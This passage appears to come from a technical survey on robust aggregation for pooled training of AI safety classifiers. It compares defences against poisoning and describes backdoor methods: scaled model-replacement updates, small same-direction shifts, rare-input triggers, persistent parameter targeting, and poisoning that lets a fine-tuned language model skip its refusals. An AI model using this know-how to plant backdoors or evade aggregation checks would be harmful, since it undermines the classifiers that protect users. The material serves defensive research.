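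Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the loss in accuracy with twenty honest participants and no attackers. They used images of handwritten digits, made some digits much rarer than others, and gave participants either random shares or shares that differed by digit. With random shares, every aggregation rule reached about 98% accuracy. When the shares differed, plain averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90%, the geometric median to 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.36%. A model can get roughly these lower scores on such uneven data by learning only the two or three most common digits. In a safety classifier, the rare categories could well include the most dangerous ones.

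One robust rule, centred clipping, did not have this problem, and its accuracy stayed at 98.78%. It starts from a guess at the average, shortens any update that lies too far from the guess, and then takes the mean. A rare signal within the clipping distance keeps its share of the result, but so does a malicious update. The coordinator also has to choose the distance without knowing how much the honest participants differ.

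Attackers can exploit these differences without sending anything false. In Karimireddy and colleagues' *mimic* attack, all the attackers copy one honest participant's update. That participant's data then count several times over, and the copies can't be distinguished from honest updates by their content. With 5 attackers among 25 participants and data that differed by digit, accuracy was 92.73% under averaging, 64.27% under the median and 37.33% under Krum. A malicious company could do something similar by always copying the member with the most unusual blocking policy, if it could see or predict that member's updates.

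### Limits that apply to every rule

To state such limits formally, researchers need a measure of heterogeneity. The usual one compares each honest participant's gradient, gᵢ, with the honest average, ḡ. It assumes that, whatever the current parameters,

the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest participants ≤ G²

G measures how much participants' data push the classifier in different directions, and it is zero when they all push the same way. A perfectly trained model would have a gradient of zero, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when a fraction a of the participants is bad, no training method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of a·G². More training doesn't help, because the coordinator still can't tell an attacker's strange update from a valuable one sent by an honest participant with unusual data.

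A single limit G is often unrealistic. Even in ordinary least-squares regression, two participants' gradients can move arbitrarily far apart as the parameters change. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the permitted disagreement grow with the average gradient:

the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest participants ≤ G² + B²·‖ḡ‖²

Here G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where ḡ is zero, and B limits how fast it grows elsewhere. They proved that f bad participants out of m are tolerable only if

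f/m < 1/(2 + B²)

The familiar limit of one half applies only when B is zero. Below the limit there is still an error floor, proportional to G² times f/(m − (2 + B²)·f). For a pool of ten this gives:

| B² | Bad fraction must be below | Most bad participants tolerable | Floor multiplier, one bad | Floor multiplier, two bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
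| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

To see what B means in practice, suppose k of the h honest organizations have seen the new trick and push a parameter by 1, while the rest push it by 0. The average push is k/h, and the average squared disagreement is (h/k − 1) times the square of that average. With G = 0 and B² = h/k − 1, the condition above simplifies to f < k, so the pool can reliably learn the trick only if the honest members who have seen it outnumber the bad members. This calculation covers only one parameter at one moment.

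In a test by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the total, even with the mixing step described below. Giving each participant only one digit is an extreme way to split the data, and nobody has published values of G or B for the logs of real AI companies. A pool could estimate them from its own updates only if it already knew which members were honest.

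### Bucketing and mixing

Two repairs make the updates more alike before the coordinator applies a robust rule. One is *bucketing*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed. Every round, the coordinator shuffles the participants into small groups, averages each group's updates, and applies the median or another robust rule to those averages. With groups of two, rare signals are more likely to influence the result, but each bad participant contaminates a whole group, so two bad participants out of ten can produce two bad groups out of five.

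*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, uses no randomness. The coordinator replaces each update with the average of the m − f updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the robust rule to these averages.

The table shows how each method treats the new trick when all ten organizations in the pool are honest but the coordinator allows for two bad ones. The bucketing column gives the average over many random groupings into pairs.

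| Organizations that have seen the trick | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Bucketing, then median | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both repairs help the median when three or four organizations have seen the trick, but not when only one or two have, which is when sharing would be most valuable. They would also give three attackers pushing in a harmful direction as much effect as three honest organizations with a real discovery.

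The repairs improve accuracy in experiments. With no attackers, bucketing raised the accuracy of median aggregation from 80.36% to 95.59% and that of the geometric median from 82.60% to 97.34%. Against the mimic attack, it raised the median's accuracy from 64.27% to 78.60%, still well below that of plain averaging.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on luck, since an unfortunate shuffle can spread the bad participants across many groups. They compared the methods on handwritten digits with strongly skewed data and 4 attackers among 17 participants. These are the lowest accuracies across five kinds of attack:

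| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its best worst-case result with mixing, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. Even the best combination fell 19 points short of the 98.0% that averaging reached without attackers, on a task that researchers consider easy.

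The theoretical guarantee for mixing is also weaker for a small pool than for a large one. κ measures how far a rule's result can lie from the honest average, and lower is better. Mixing changes κ to at most 8f/(m − f) × (κ + 1). For a rule with κ = 1, this is an improvement only if the pool has more than 17 participants for every bad one. In a pool of ten with one bad participant, the formula gives 1.8, which is worse than 1. Mixing may still help such a pool, as it did in the experiments with 17 participants, but the guarantee doesn't show that it will.

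### When plain averaging does better

If robust rules discard honest information, they should do worse than averaging whenever the attack is mild enough. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) found this in *FedReason* with ten simulated participants, about the size of a plausible industry pool. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, with moderately skewed data and three malicious participants. In one attack, the three reversed and tripled their updates. In the other, they trained normally on wrong labels, replacing each class number y with 9 − y. The table gives accuracy, and the last column shows the attackers' share of the combined update when they flipped labels.

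| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Flipped labels | Attackers' share, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% | 29.1% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% | 26.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 27.0% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 2.4% |

When attackers reversed their updates, plain averaging did no better than guessing, while the median and trimmed mean did far better. When attackers flipped labels, the median and trimmed mean did about seven points worse than averaging. The last column suggests why. A participant that trains normally on wrong labels sends an update of ordinary size, so these two methods barely reduced the attackers' share, yet they still discarded honest values at the extremes. Krum excluded the attackers almost completely, but it used only one participant's update each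 round, and no single participant had representative data.

These figures come from two runs per attack. Averaging's result with flipped labels varied by several points between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. The effect of the rules without an attack is also uncertain. Over the same two runs, the median scored 2.4 points lower than averaging, but the median's own results varied by more than that. Krum's loss of 34 points is far too large to be chance.

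*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) provides theoretical support for the result with flipped labels. It proves that when participants' data differ enough and attackers can only corrupt labels, no method can beat the mean's error by more than a constant factor. Wrong labels are among the most likely problems in pooled safety training, even without a malicious member, so a pool that adopts the median to stop a saboteur may handle them worse than it would with the mean.

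FLTrust was the best rule in the table under both attacks. It compares each update with one that the coordinator computes from a small trusted dataset, here 500 images. FedReason has a language model inspect the updates and write the combining rule as a short program. It came within about a point of FLTrust on average.

The language model also misclassified unusual data as poisoning. In a run without any attackers, it flagged two participants because their updates pushed the shared model strongly away from predicting class 9, and it excluded both in 36 of the next 40 rounds. Neither participant had any images of class 9, and honest training on such data has that effect. A company whose users never ask about explosives could be flagged for the same reason, since its updates would contain no evidence that such questions are ever harmful.

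### Does robustness defeat the purpose of pooling?

In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue that the problem is not limited to any particular rule. They divide defences into two families. One accepts updates that lie close to some reference point, and the other tests how an update changes the model's behaviour on known examples.

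Their first theorem concerns checks based on distance. If a participant could choose the reference point and the permitted distance so well that the check never made a mistake, that participant could train a good model alone by searching for updates that pass. The search might take impractically long, but the proof only concerns what the participant knows. Such a participant has nothing to gain from the pool. Anyone who does have something to learn must use an imperfect check, and an attacker can send harmful updates that pass it. Reducing the permitted distance slows the attacker, but it also slows honest learning.

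The second theorem similarly shows that a participant can accurately judge how an update behaves only if the participant's own test examples represent the whole problem, in which case it could have trained on them. Raynal and Troncoso tested this with ten honest participants and counted an update as harmful if it increased the error on the full dataset. A participant holding a random tenth of the training data wrongly accepted 32% or 37% of the harmful updates, depending on the check. When a participant had seen only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful.

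They also tested three distance-based defences on medical data, using another study's set-up, with two malicious participants out of ten. The models learned to predict that nobody had diabetes, yet their final error rate of 32% was as good as the best result in the earlier study. Similarly, a safety classifier that labels every prompt harmless would be 99.9% accurate if one prompt in a thousand were harmful. The attackers in this test could see the other participants' updates before sending their own, which would be difficult in a well-run pool.

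The best reply is that a defence doesn't have to be perfect. The first theorem shows that no check can avoid all errors and still leave something to learn. But it leaves open the possibility of limiting the damage, which is all that the median and the trimmed mean are meant to do. A pool can be worth joining even if a bad member makes it somewhat worse. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some uses, such as advertising, could tolerate the remaining risk, but say that medicine could not. A safety classifier can probably tolerate less risk than advertising but more than medicine, depending on what other safeguards are in place.

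Judging updates may also take much less data than training a model. In the test by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, FLTrust kept accuracy above 85% under both attacks with only 500 trusted images, far too few to train a comparable network from scratch. The second theorem links a coordinator's ability to judge updates to its ability to do the task, but this result suggests that it can be good at judging long before it is good at the task. However, the conditions were favourable, because the trusted images came from the same source as the test images and the attackers did not try to get past the check.

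Karimireddy and colleagues also show that the error floor disappears if the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so G is zero and an attacker who keeps pushing the model becomes easier to spot. Large neural networks often can fit all their training data, but no classifier can fit everyone's data if companies in the pool label the same prompt differently. The proof also requires B² to be below 1/(60·c·a), where c is a constant that depends on the combining rule. With c = 1 and one bad participant in ten (a = 0.1), B² must be below 0.17. If only one of the nine honest members has seen a new trick, B² is 8, far above that limit.

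These replies work best for harms the pool's members already understand. A coordinator can assemble trusted examples of common fraud or known malware requests and use them to judge updates. If only one member has seen a trick, the trusted dataset has no examples of it, and the coordinator cannot tell from the update alone whether that member is reporting a real trick or attacking the classifier.

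## Why do backdoors get past robust aggregation?

One organization in ten can get a backdoor past the median, even though the median ignores a new trick that only one in ten has seen. An honest organization does nothing to get its discovery past the rule, while an attacker can choose which behaviour to plant, shape its updates to resemble the others, and repeat the attempt every round. Robust aggregation guarantees only that each round's result stays near the honest average, and a backdoor can be a small change.

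### Small shifts in the same direction

In the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, one participant scales up its update enough to survive averaging. In their image tests with 100 participants, a single such update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then gradually faded as honest updates accumulated. Training on bad examples without scaling the update failed in the same test because averaging cancelled most of the effect.

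Limiting the size of updates stops the simple version of this attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a version designed to be harder to detect, in which the attacker's training penalizes any deviation from what the coordinator considers normal. They found that Krum could help the attacker, because if it selects the malicious update, it discards all the honest ones.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed how much an attacker can do within the normal variation between honest updates. Suppose eight honest participants propose values for one parameter, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and two attackers send values slightly above most of these. In each round, the median moves up one place in the honest ranking, or about 0.3σ, and stays within the honest range. The average of eight honest values is typically off by about 0.35σ by chance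 alone, so nobody would notice the shift in a single round. Over 100 rounds, however, the chance errors partly cancel and add up to about 3.5σ, while the attackers' shifts all go the same way and add up to about 30σ.

This calculation assumes that honest training doesn't push the parameter back. It will if the shift makes the classifier worse on honest participants' data, so an attacker needs a change that affects how the classifier handles inputs with the trigger but has little effect on other inputs.

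Baruch and colleagues tested their attack with 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, which is the most that Bulyan is designed to tolerate. The attackers didn't see the honest updates and estimated the normal variation from their own data. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model labelled as the attackers wanted.

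| Rule | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% |

With ten classes of photograph, 7.3% is no better than chance, so plain averaging resisted the backdoor completely. It diluted the attackers' small shift with 39 honest updates, while the robust rules gave more weight to values near the middle. But averaging isn't safe against larger shifts, which made the backdoor work every time on the digits. Under the robust rules, ordinary accuracy on photographs also fell by 4 to 8 points during the attack, which a coordinator might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect.

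### Inputs that honest participants don't have

Honest participants correct a classifier only where it makes mistakes on their own data. Suppose the classifier computes a harm score by adding up a weight for each feature of a prompt, and two features, A and B, always occur together in ordinary traffic. An attacker lowers A's weight by 5 and raises B's by 5. Ordinary prompts score the same as before because the two changes cancel. A prompt with A but not B scores 5 points lower, which may be enough to get it past the classifier.

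Ordinary test prompts won't reveal this change, and honest training won't undo it. A and B always occur together in honest data, so honest updates move both weights by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved a general version of this for neural networks. If small alterations to some rare inputs can fool a model, then a change to one layer's parameters can make the model fail on the unaltered inputs while its answers on ordinary ones stay the same. The size of the necessary change is at most

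ε·√k / ρ

where ε is the size of the alterations, k is the number of rare inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. The proof requires the layer to be at least as wide as the number of examples, which a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of prompts would not satisfy. In such a classifier the attacker might have to accept some effect on ordinary prompts. They also proved that checking a network for every possible backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases, although a practical test may still find many backdoors.

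In one set of experiments, attackers taught an image classifier that Southwest Airlines planes were trucks, and a sentiment classifier that positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos were negative. The tweet attack is more like an attack on a safety classifier, since its trigger is a whole subject. An attacker took part once every ten rounds. When it tuned its updates to stay within the permitted size, it got past all the defences tested, including clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Adding more noise to the model stopped the plane backdoor but also lowered accuracy, especially on correctly labelled pictures of the same rare planes.

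Krum stopped attackers who trained on mislabelled planes in the normal way. But when Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest participants, Krum never selected their updates either. The rule therefore excluded honest participants with rare data, while an attacker who tuned its update could still get it accepted.

The attack weakened as more of the honest participants held correctly labelled examples of the rare input, because their training partly erased the backdoor. It was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of these examples. An attacker would therefore do better to target a subject that hardly any members of the pool see.

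### Parameters that honest training leaves alone

A backdoor that fades within a few rounds is of limited use, so later work tried to make backdoors last. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) targeted parameters that training changes little, because honest updates are less likely to overwrite them. Across ten language and image tasks, this could double how long existing backdoors survived after the attacker stopped.

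An earlier result shows why this can work in text. In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the parameters represented individual words, and participants changed only those for words in their own data. If a trigger used rare words, honest participants hardly changed the parameters for those words. Limiting the total size of an update doesn't address this, because the attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change on a few such parameters. The median should give the attacker less room, since honest participants' values for these parameters lie close together.

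*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that this approach's benefit depends on whether the attackers train on the same data. Attackers with different data chose different parameters, which together overlapped more with the ones honest training uses, a problem that a single malicious company wouldn't have.

### What a common benchmark found

Published attacks and defences are hard to compare because researchers test them under different conditions. Dao and colleagues built a benchmark to run them under the same ones. Their main tests on photographs had 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Those on handwritten characters had 3,550 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker controlled 10% of participants, so the photograph tests averaged one malicious participant per round, as in a pool of ten with one bad member. About a third of those rounds had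 none, and some had two or more.

The attacks began once the model was fully trained and continued for 300 rounds. The malicious participants trained on data in which almost a third of the examples were poisoned, and did not scale up their updates. There were five kinds of trigger:

- *Fixed pattern*: the same small patch on every image.
- *Distributed pattern*: a patch that attackers plant in pieces, with each one teaching the model a different piece.
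- *Edge case*: rare inputs, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.
- *A3FL*: a patch that the attackers keep adjusting to suit the current model.
- *IBA*: a trigger generated by a second network, which the attackers train against the current model.

The table gives the attack success rate on photographs, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a parameter when too few participants agree on its direction.

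| Rule | Fixed | Distributed | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
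| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

The median did little better than averaging against most of these attacks, and the trimmed mean did worse. Dao and colleagues attribute the failure to how little each of the hundreds of malicious updates differs from an honest one. The trimmed mean and clipping did work in a separate test, where all the attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round. The trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.8%, and clipping cut it to zero.

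The gap between averaging and the trimmed mean may partly reflect a difference in step size, meaning how much of each combined update the coordinator applies. The benchmark also found that backdoors take hold more slowly and last longer when the step size is small. With a fixed pattern, averaging's backdoor peaked lower than the trimmed mean's (70.5% against 94.6%) but stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, compared with 20 for the trimmed mean.

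Krum's strong results in the table depended on the attack. Edge-case attacks succeeded against it 96.5% of the time on handwriting, and scaled-up updates succeeded 75.8% of the time on photographs. The attackers' scaled-up updates lay close to one another, and Krum favors updates that are close together.

The robust learning rate did best overall against backdoors, but it reduced accuracy too much. When models were trained from scratch with no attackers present, accuracy was 27.9% with this rule, compared with 74.8% with averaging, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. Attacks were also more successful in some rounds than the rule's averages suggest. On photographs, each of the five attacks reached 100% success against it in at least one round, and an organization that deployed the model from such a round would have been fully exposed.

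No aggregation rule reliably stopped the triggers that adapt to the model. On photographs, IBA's success rate reached 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything. Its trigger exploits weaknesses that the honestly trained model already has. Even the best possible aggregation rule can only reproduce that model, so it would leave those weaknesses in place. Every member of a pool receives the current classifier and can search it for such weaknesses.

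The benchmark's text tests were narrower. Dao and colleagues used scaled-up updates to attack a sentiment classifier built on ALBERT, a small language model, with an added opening sentence as the trigger. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Ordinary accuracy dropped by about three points at first and then recovered. They don't report how well the robust rules would have worked against this attack.

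### How few attackers are enough

The benchmark's attackers didn't know which rule the coordinator was using. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker who knows the rule, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one. In the paper's theory, a backdoor is characterized by δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust aggregation and outlier detection work when δ is large. When δ is small, the coordinator can remove the backdoor by briefly retraining the combined model on trusted data. A coordinator that uses only one of these two kinds of defense remains vulnerable at some distances, so the paper recommends using both.

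The test used 20 participants and the same kind of photographs. The table shows the smallest number of attackers that broke each defence, with the attack success rate in brackets. "Broke" appears to mean a success rate above 50%.

| Defence | On its own | With retraining on trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (99.6%) | 1 (87.5%) |
| Clipping | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | not broken by 8 (26.9%) |
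| Median-of-means | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | not broken by 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | not broken by 8 (35.5%) |

Median-of-means works like bucketing followed by the median. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three measures of distance. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested them against only seven, including a variant of median-of-means that gave nearly the same results.

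Three of the combinations still limited the attack when 8 of the 20 participants were malicious, even though the attacker knew a lot. They also did so when participants' data differed and on handwritten digits. However, when 35.5% of triggered inputs still succeed, a person who wants a harmful answer can try again with different wording. Accuracy in these three cases was between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with 83.0% for the undefended model when one participant attacked it.

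Retraining barely helped median-of-means. Attackers can shift the median only slightly for any one parameter, but the shifts add up across the whole network to a change too large for retraining to undo.

The trusted dataset had 2,000 images, slightly fewer than the average participant held. A pool could probably assemble that much text, but what the data covers may matter more than how much there is. In the example with features A and B, retraining on ordinary prompts would leave the backdoor untouched however small it was, because those prompts never contain A without B. The distance δ doesn't capture this. Fenaux and colleagues tried no existing rare-input attacks against their combined defences, and they leave tests on text to future work.

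### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned examples can matter much more than their share of the data, so a large pool may not protect against them. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

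The reason is probably the same as for rare-input attacks. Only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so adding clean documents does little to contradict what the model learns about it. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

A second experiment is closer to safety training. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, the added examples were all harmless instructions. Every run used as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether many more correct refusals would have weakened the attack.

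None of this training was federated, so Souly and colleagues didn't study the dilution that averaging adds. If one company's logs contain 250 poisoned prompts, its own model may learn the backdoor, but in a pool of ten equal members the coordinator applies only a tenth of that company's update. However, a member that trains on the same contaminated logs every round keeps adding training steps on poisoned data, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of these in succession to learn a backdoor. The relevant number for a pool may therefore not be 250, and recruiting more honest members won't necessarily make a fixed amount of poison harmless.

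### Phones and companies

The main objection is that these experiments give attackers too much power. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Unlike in earlier work, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same digits. The attack was much less effective when the attacker controlled under 1% of participants, and it became harder as it targeted more people's handwriting. Even with one attacker in every round, a suitable limit on update size largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. With a looser limit, adding a little noise helped.

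Wang and colleagues responded the following year with "Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", which showed that backdoors targeting rare inputs could get past the same defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues were later sceptical about the threat from attacks on overall accuracy. They found that simple clipping protected phone-scale systems as well as more elaborate rules did, and that capping how much data each participant could contribute was highly effective against data poisoning.

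The benchmark gives the sceptics some support. Dao and colleagues found errors in several published attacks. The original code for A3FL, for example, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became significantly weaker once they fixed the error. The distributed attack was far less effective when its attackers didn't all take part in the same rounds.

The sceptics are reassured mainly by the small share of attackers, which doesn't carry over to a pool of companies. One bad member in a pool of twelve is 8.3% of the pool, and its share would fall below 1% only if the pool had more than 100 members. Suppose each of the twelve companies has a 1% chance per year of an insider or intruder tampering with its updates. There is then an 11% chance each year that at least one company is compromised. A compromised company takes part in every round, so it can renew its backdoor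 each time and doesn't need one that lasts.

Clipping also gives less protection in a small pool. In the test by Sun and colleagues, a size limit of 3 worked, and most honest updates measured less than 2. With 30 participants per round, one attacker could move the average by at most 3/30, or 0.1. With 12 participants, the same limit allows 0.25. To get back to 0.1, the coordinator would have to lower the limit to 1.2, which would probably shorten many honest updates too. The figures would differ for a text classifier, but under any given limit, one member of a small pool has more influence than one phone among many.

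The sceptics have stronger arguments about motive and knowledge. A company is easier to sue than an anonymous phone owner. Unlike the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*, it would also rarely see its competitors' updates before sending its own. But the benchmark's attackers didn't see honest updates either, and they still planted backdoors when about one participant in ten was malicious. Contracts deter a company mainly if it expects to be caught. An update ten times the normal size is good evidence against whoever sent it. If every update looks normal, the coordinator would have to find a pattern across hundreds of rounds and then rule out the possibility that the company has unusual customers.

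## Can reputation scores single out bad participants?

Reputation scores are meant to find such patterns automatically. The coordinator keeps a record of each participant's updates, turns it into a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the participant's weight by that score. If nine of ten equal participants score 1 and the tenth scores 0.5, the tenth's share of the result falls from 10% to 5.3%. An attacker can offset this by sending an update twice as large, so the coordinator needs a size limit as well. The coordinator also has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

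### Where the score comes from

Scoring participants by how closely their updates agree with the others takes the fewest resources, because the coordinator needs no data. The coordinator gives an update a good mark if it lies close to the rest, or if a rule such as Krum would keep it. However, a backdoored update that gets past Krum also earns its sender a good mark.

FLTrust bases the score instead on agreement with an update that the coordinator computes from its own small trusted dataset, called the root dataset.

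Other systems measure how much each update contributes to accuracy on a test set. Simply comparing accuracy with and without the update undervalues knowledge that participants share. Suppose A and B can each teach the classifier to recognize a common fraud, which adds 6 points of accuracy, and only C can teach it a new trick, which adds 3. Removing either A or B alone would not lower accuracy, so both would score zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging each participant's gain over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Whichever of A and B joins first adds the 6 points, and each is first in half the orders, so each scores 3, the same as C. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of updates, 1,024 for ten participants and over a million for twenty, so it could be practical for a small pool.

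If the test set has no examples of C's trick, C scores zero by either measure. Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), 40% of participants labeled dogs as cats. The shared model no longer recognized any dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. A coordinator that measured accuracy separately for each category would have caught this.

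Backdoors are harder to catch this way because they needn't reduce accuracy in any category. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) tested AutoDFL on three sets of images. AutoDFL ranks updates by their effect on accuracy and loss, and in these tests it kept the best 13 of 20 each round. Six of the 20 participants were malicious. When they tried to damage the model generally, AutoDFL rejected at least 85% of their updates. When they planted backdoors and participants' data differed, it rejected 39% to 54%, not far above the 35% expected from rejecting seven updates at random. In one backdoor test with evenly shared data, it rejected only 18%, so the backdoored updates must have looked better than the honest ones.

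### A score with memory

A single round tells the coordinator little, so many systems add up marks over time. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) describes one that counts the rounds in which a participant's update seemed reliable or unreliable, with an allowance for uncertainty. Old marks should count for less than new ones, and a simple way to arrange this is to multiply all the existing marks by a factor g, slightly below 1, before adding each round's mark. The score is then

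good marks / (good marks + bad marks)

After a long clean record, a participant's good marks add up to 1 + g + g² + …, which is 1/(1 − g), or 20 if g is 0.95. If the participant then turns bad and the coordinator recognizes every bad update, the good marks shrink to gᵏ/(1 − g) after k bad rounds. New bad marks replace what the good ones lose, so the total stays at 1/(1 − g). The score is the good marks' share of that total, which is gᵏ. With g = 0.95, the score is 0.51 after 13 bad rounds and 0.49 after 14, so the participant keeps over half its weight for 13 rounds after the coordinator first catches it.

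Faster forgetting shortens this period, at a price:

| g | Bad rounds before the score drops below half | Total influence while bad, in full-weight rounds | Good rounds needed to climb from 0 to half | Typical swing in an honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 69 | ±0.03 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 | 14 | ±0.07 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 4 | ±0.14 |

The last column covers the case where honest updates get a bad mark at random a quarter of the time, about the rate Bouchiha and Blanc measured for Krum-based filters under backdoor attacks. An honest participant's score then averages 0.75. With g = 0.8, that score often drops to 0.6 by chance, and an attacker can clear its record in a few rounds.

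Remembering participants' past contributions can also help an honest participant that has found something new. In *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that detects web pages on sensitive subjects such as health and religion. It is the closest system in this section to a safety classifier, although its participants were users of a browser extension rather than organizations, and it used about a thousand weighted terms instead of the full text. An earlier classifier, trained on pages from before the pandemic, correctly classified 88% of health pages but only 53% of pages about COVID-19. Chu and colleagues object that robust aggregation rules discard the first reports of such new content, or give them less weight, until more participants have seen it.

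For each parameter, Chu and colleagues' system fits an outlier-resistant line through the participants' sorted values and marks values far from the line as suspicious. A participant's reputation depends on its past marks, and the published code lets old marks fade or drop out of a sliding window. They report that the system learned 1.6 to 2.4 times faster than six alternatives, including the median and FLTrust. It also quickly learned to recognize COVID-19 pages from real users' inconsistent labels.

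However, a decaying score treats a company that begins to report a new trick the same as one that begins to attack. Both send unusual updates and receive bad marks, and with g = 0.95 both keep over half their weight for 13 rounds. That may be long enough for other companies to encounter the same trick and report it too. If the coordinator shortens this period to stop attackers sooner, discoveries also have less time to spread.

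It isn't clear that reputation scores improve detection much. Bouchiha and Blanc tested a filter based on nearest-neighbour mixing and Multi-Krum, with and without reputation scores. On photographs, both versions caught 98% to 99% of the backdoored updates and rejected 22% to 24% of the honest ones, so nearly all the protection came from the filter.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, base the score on a root dataset and use no memory at all. Each round works like this:

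1. The coordinator trains the current model on the root dataset, which in most of their tests held 100 examples. This gives the coordinator an update of its own, Δ₀.
2. It computes the cosine between Δ₀ and each participant's update Δᵢ. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
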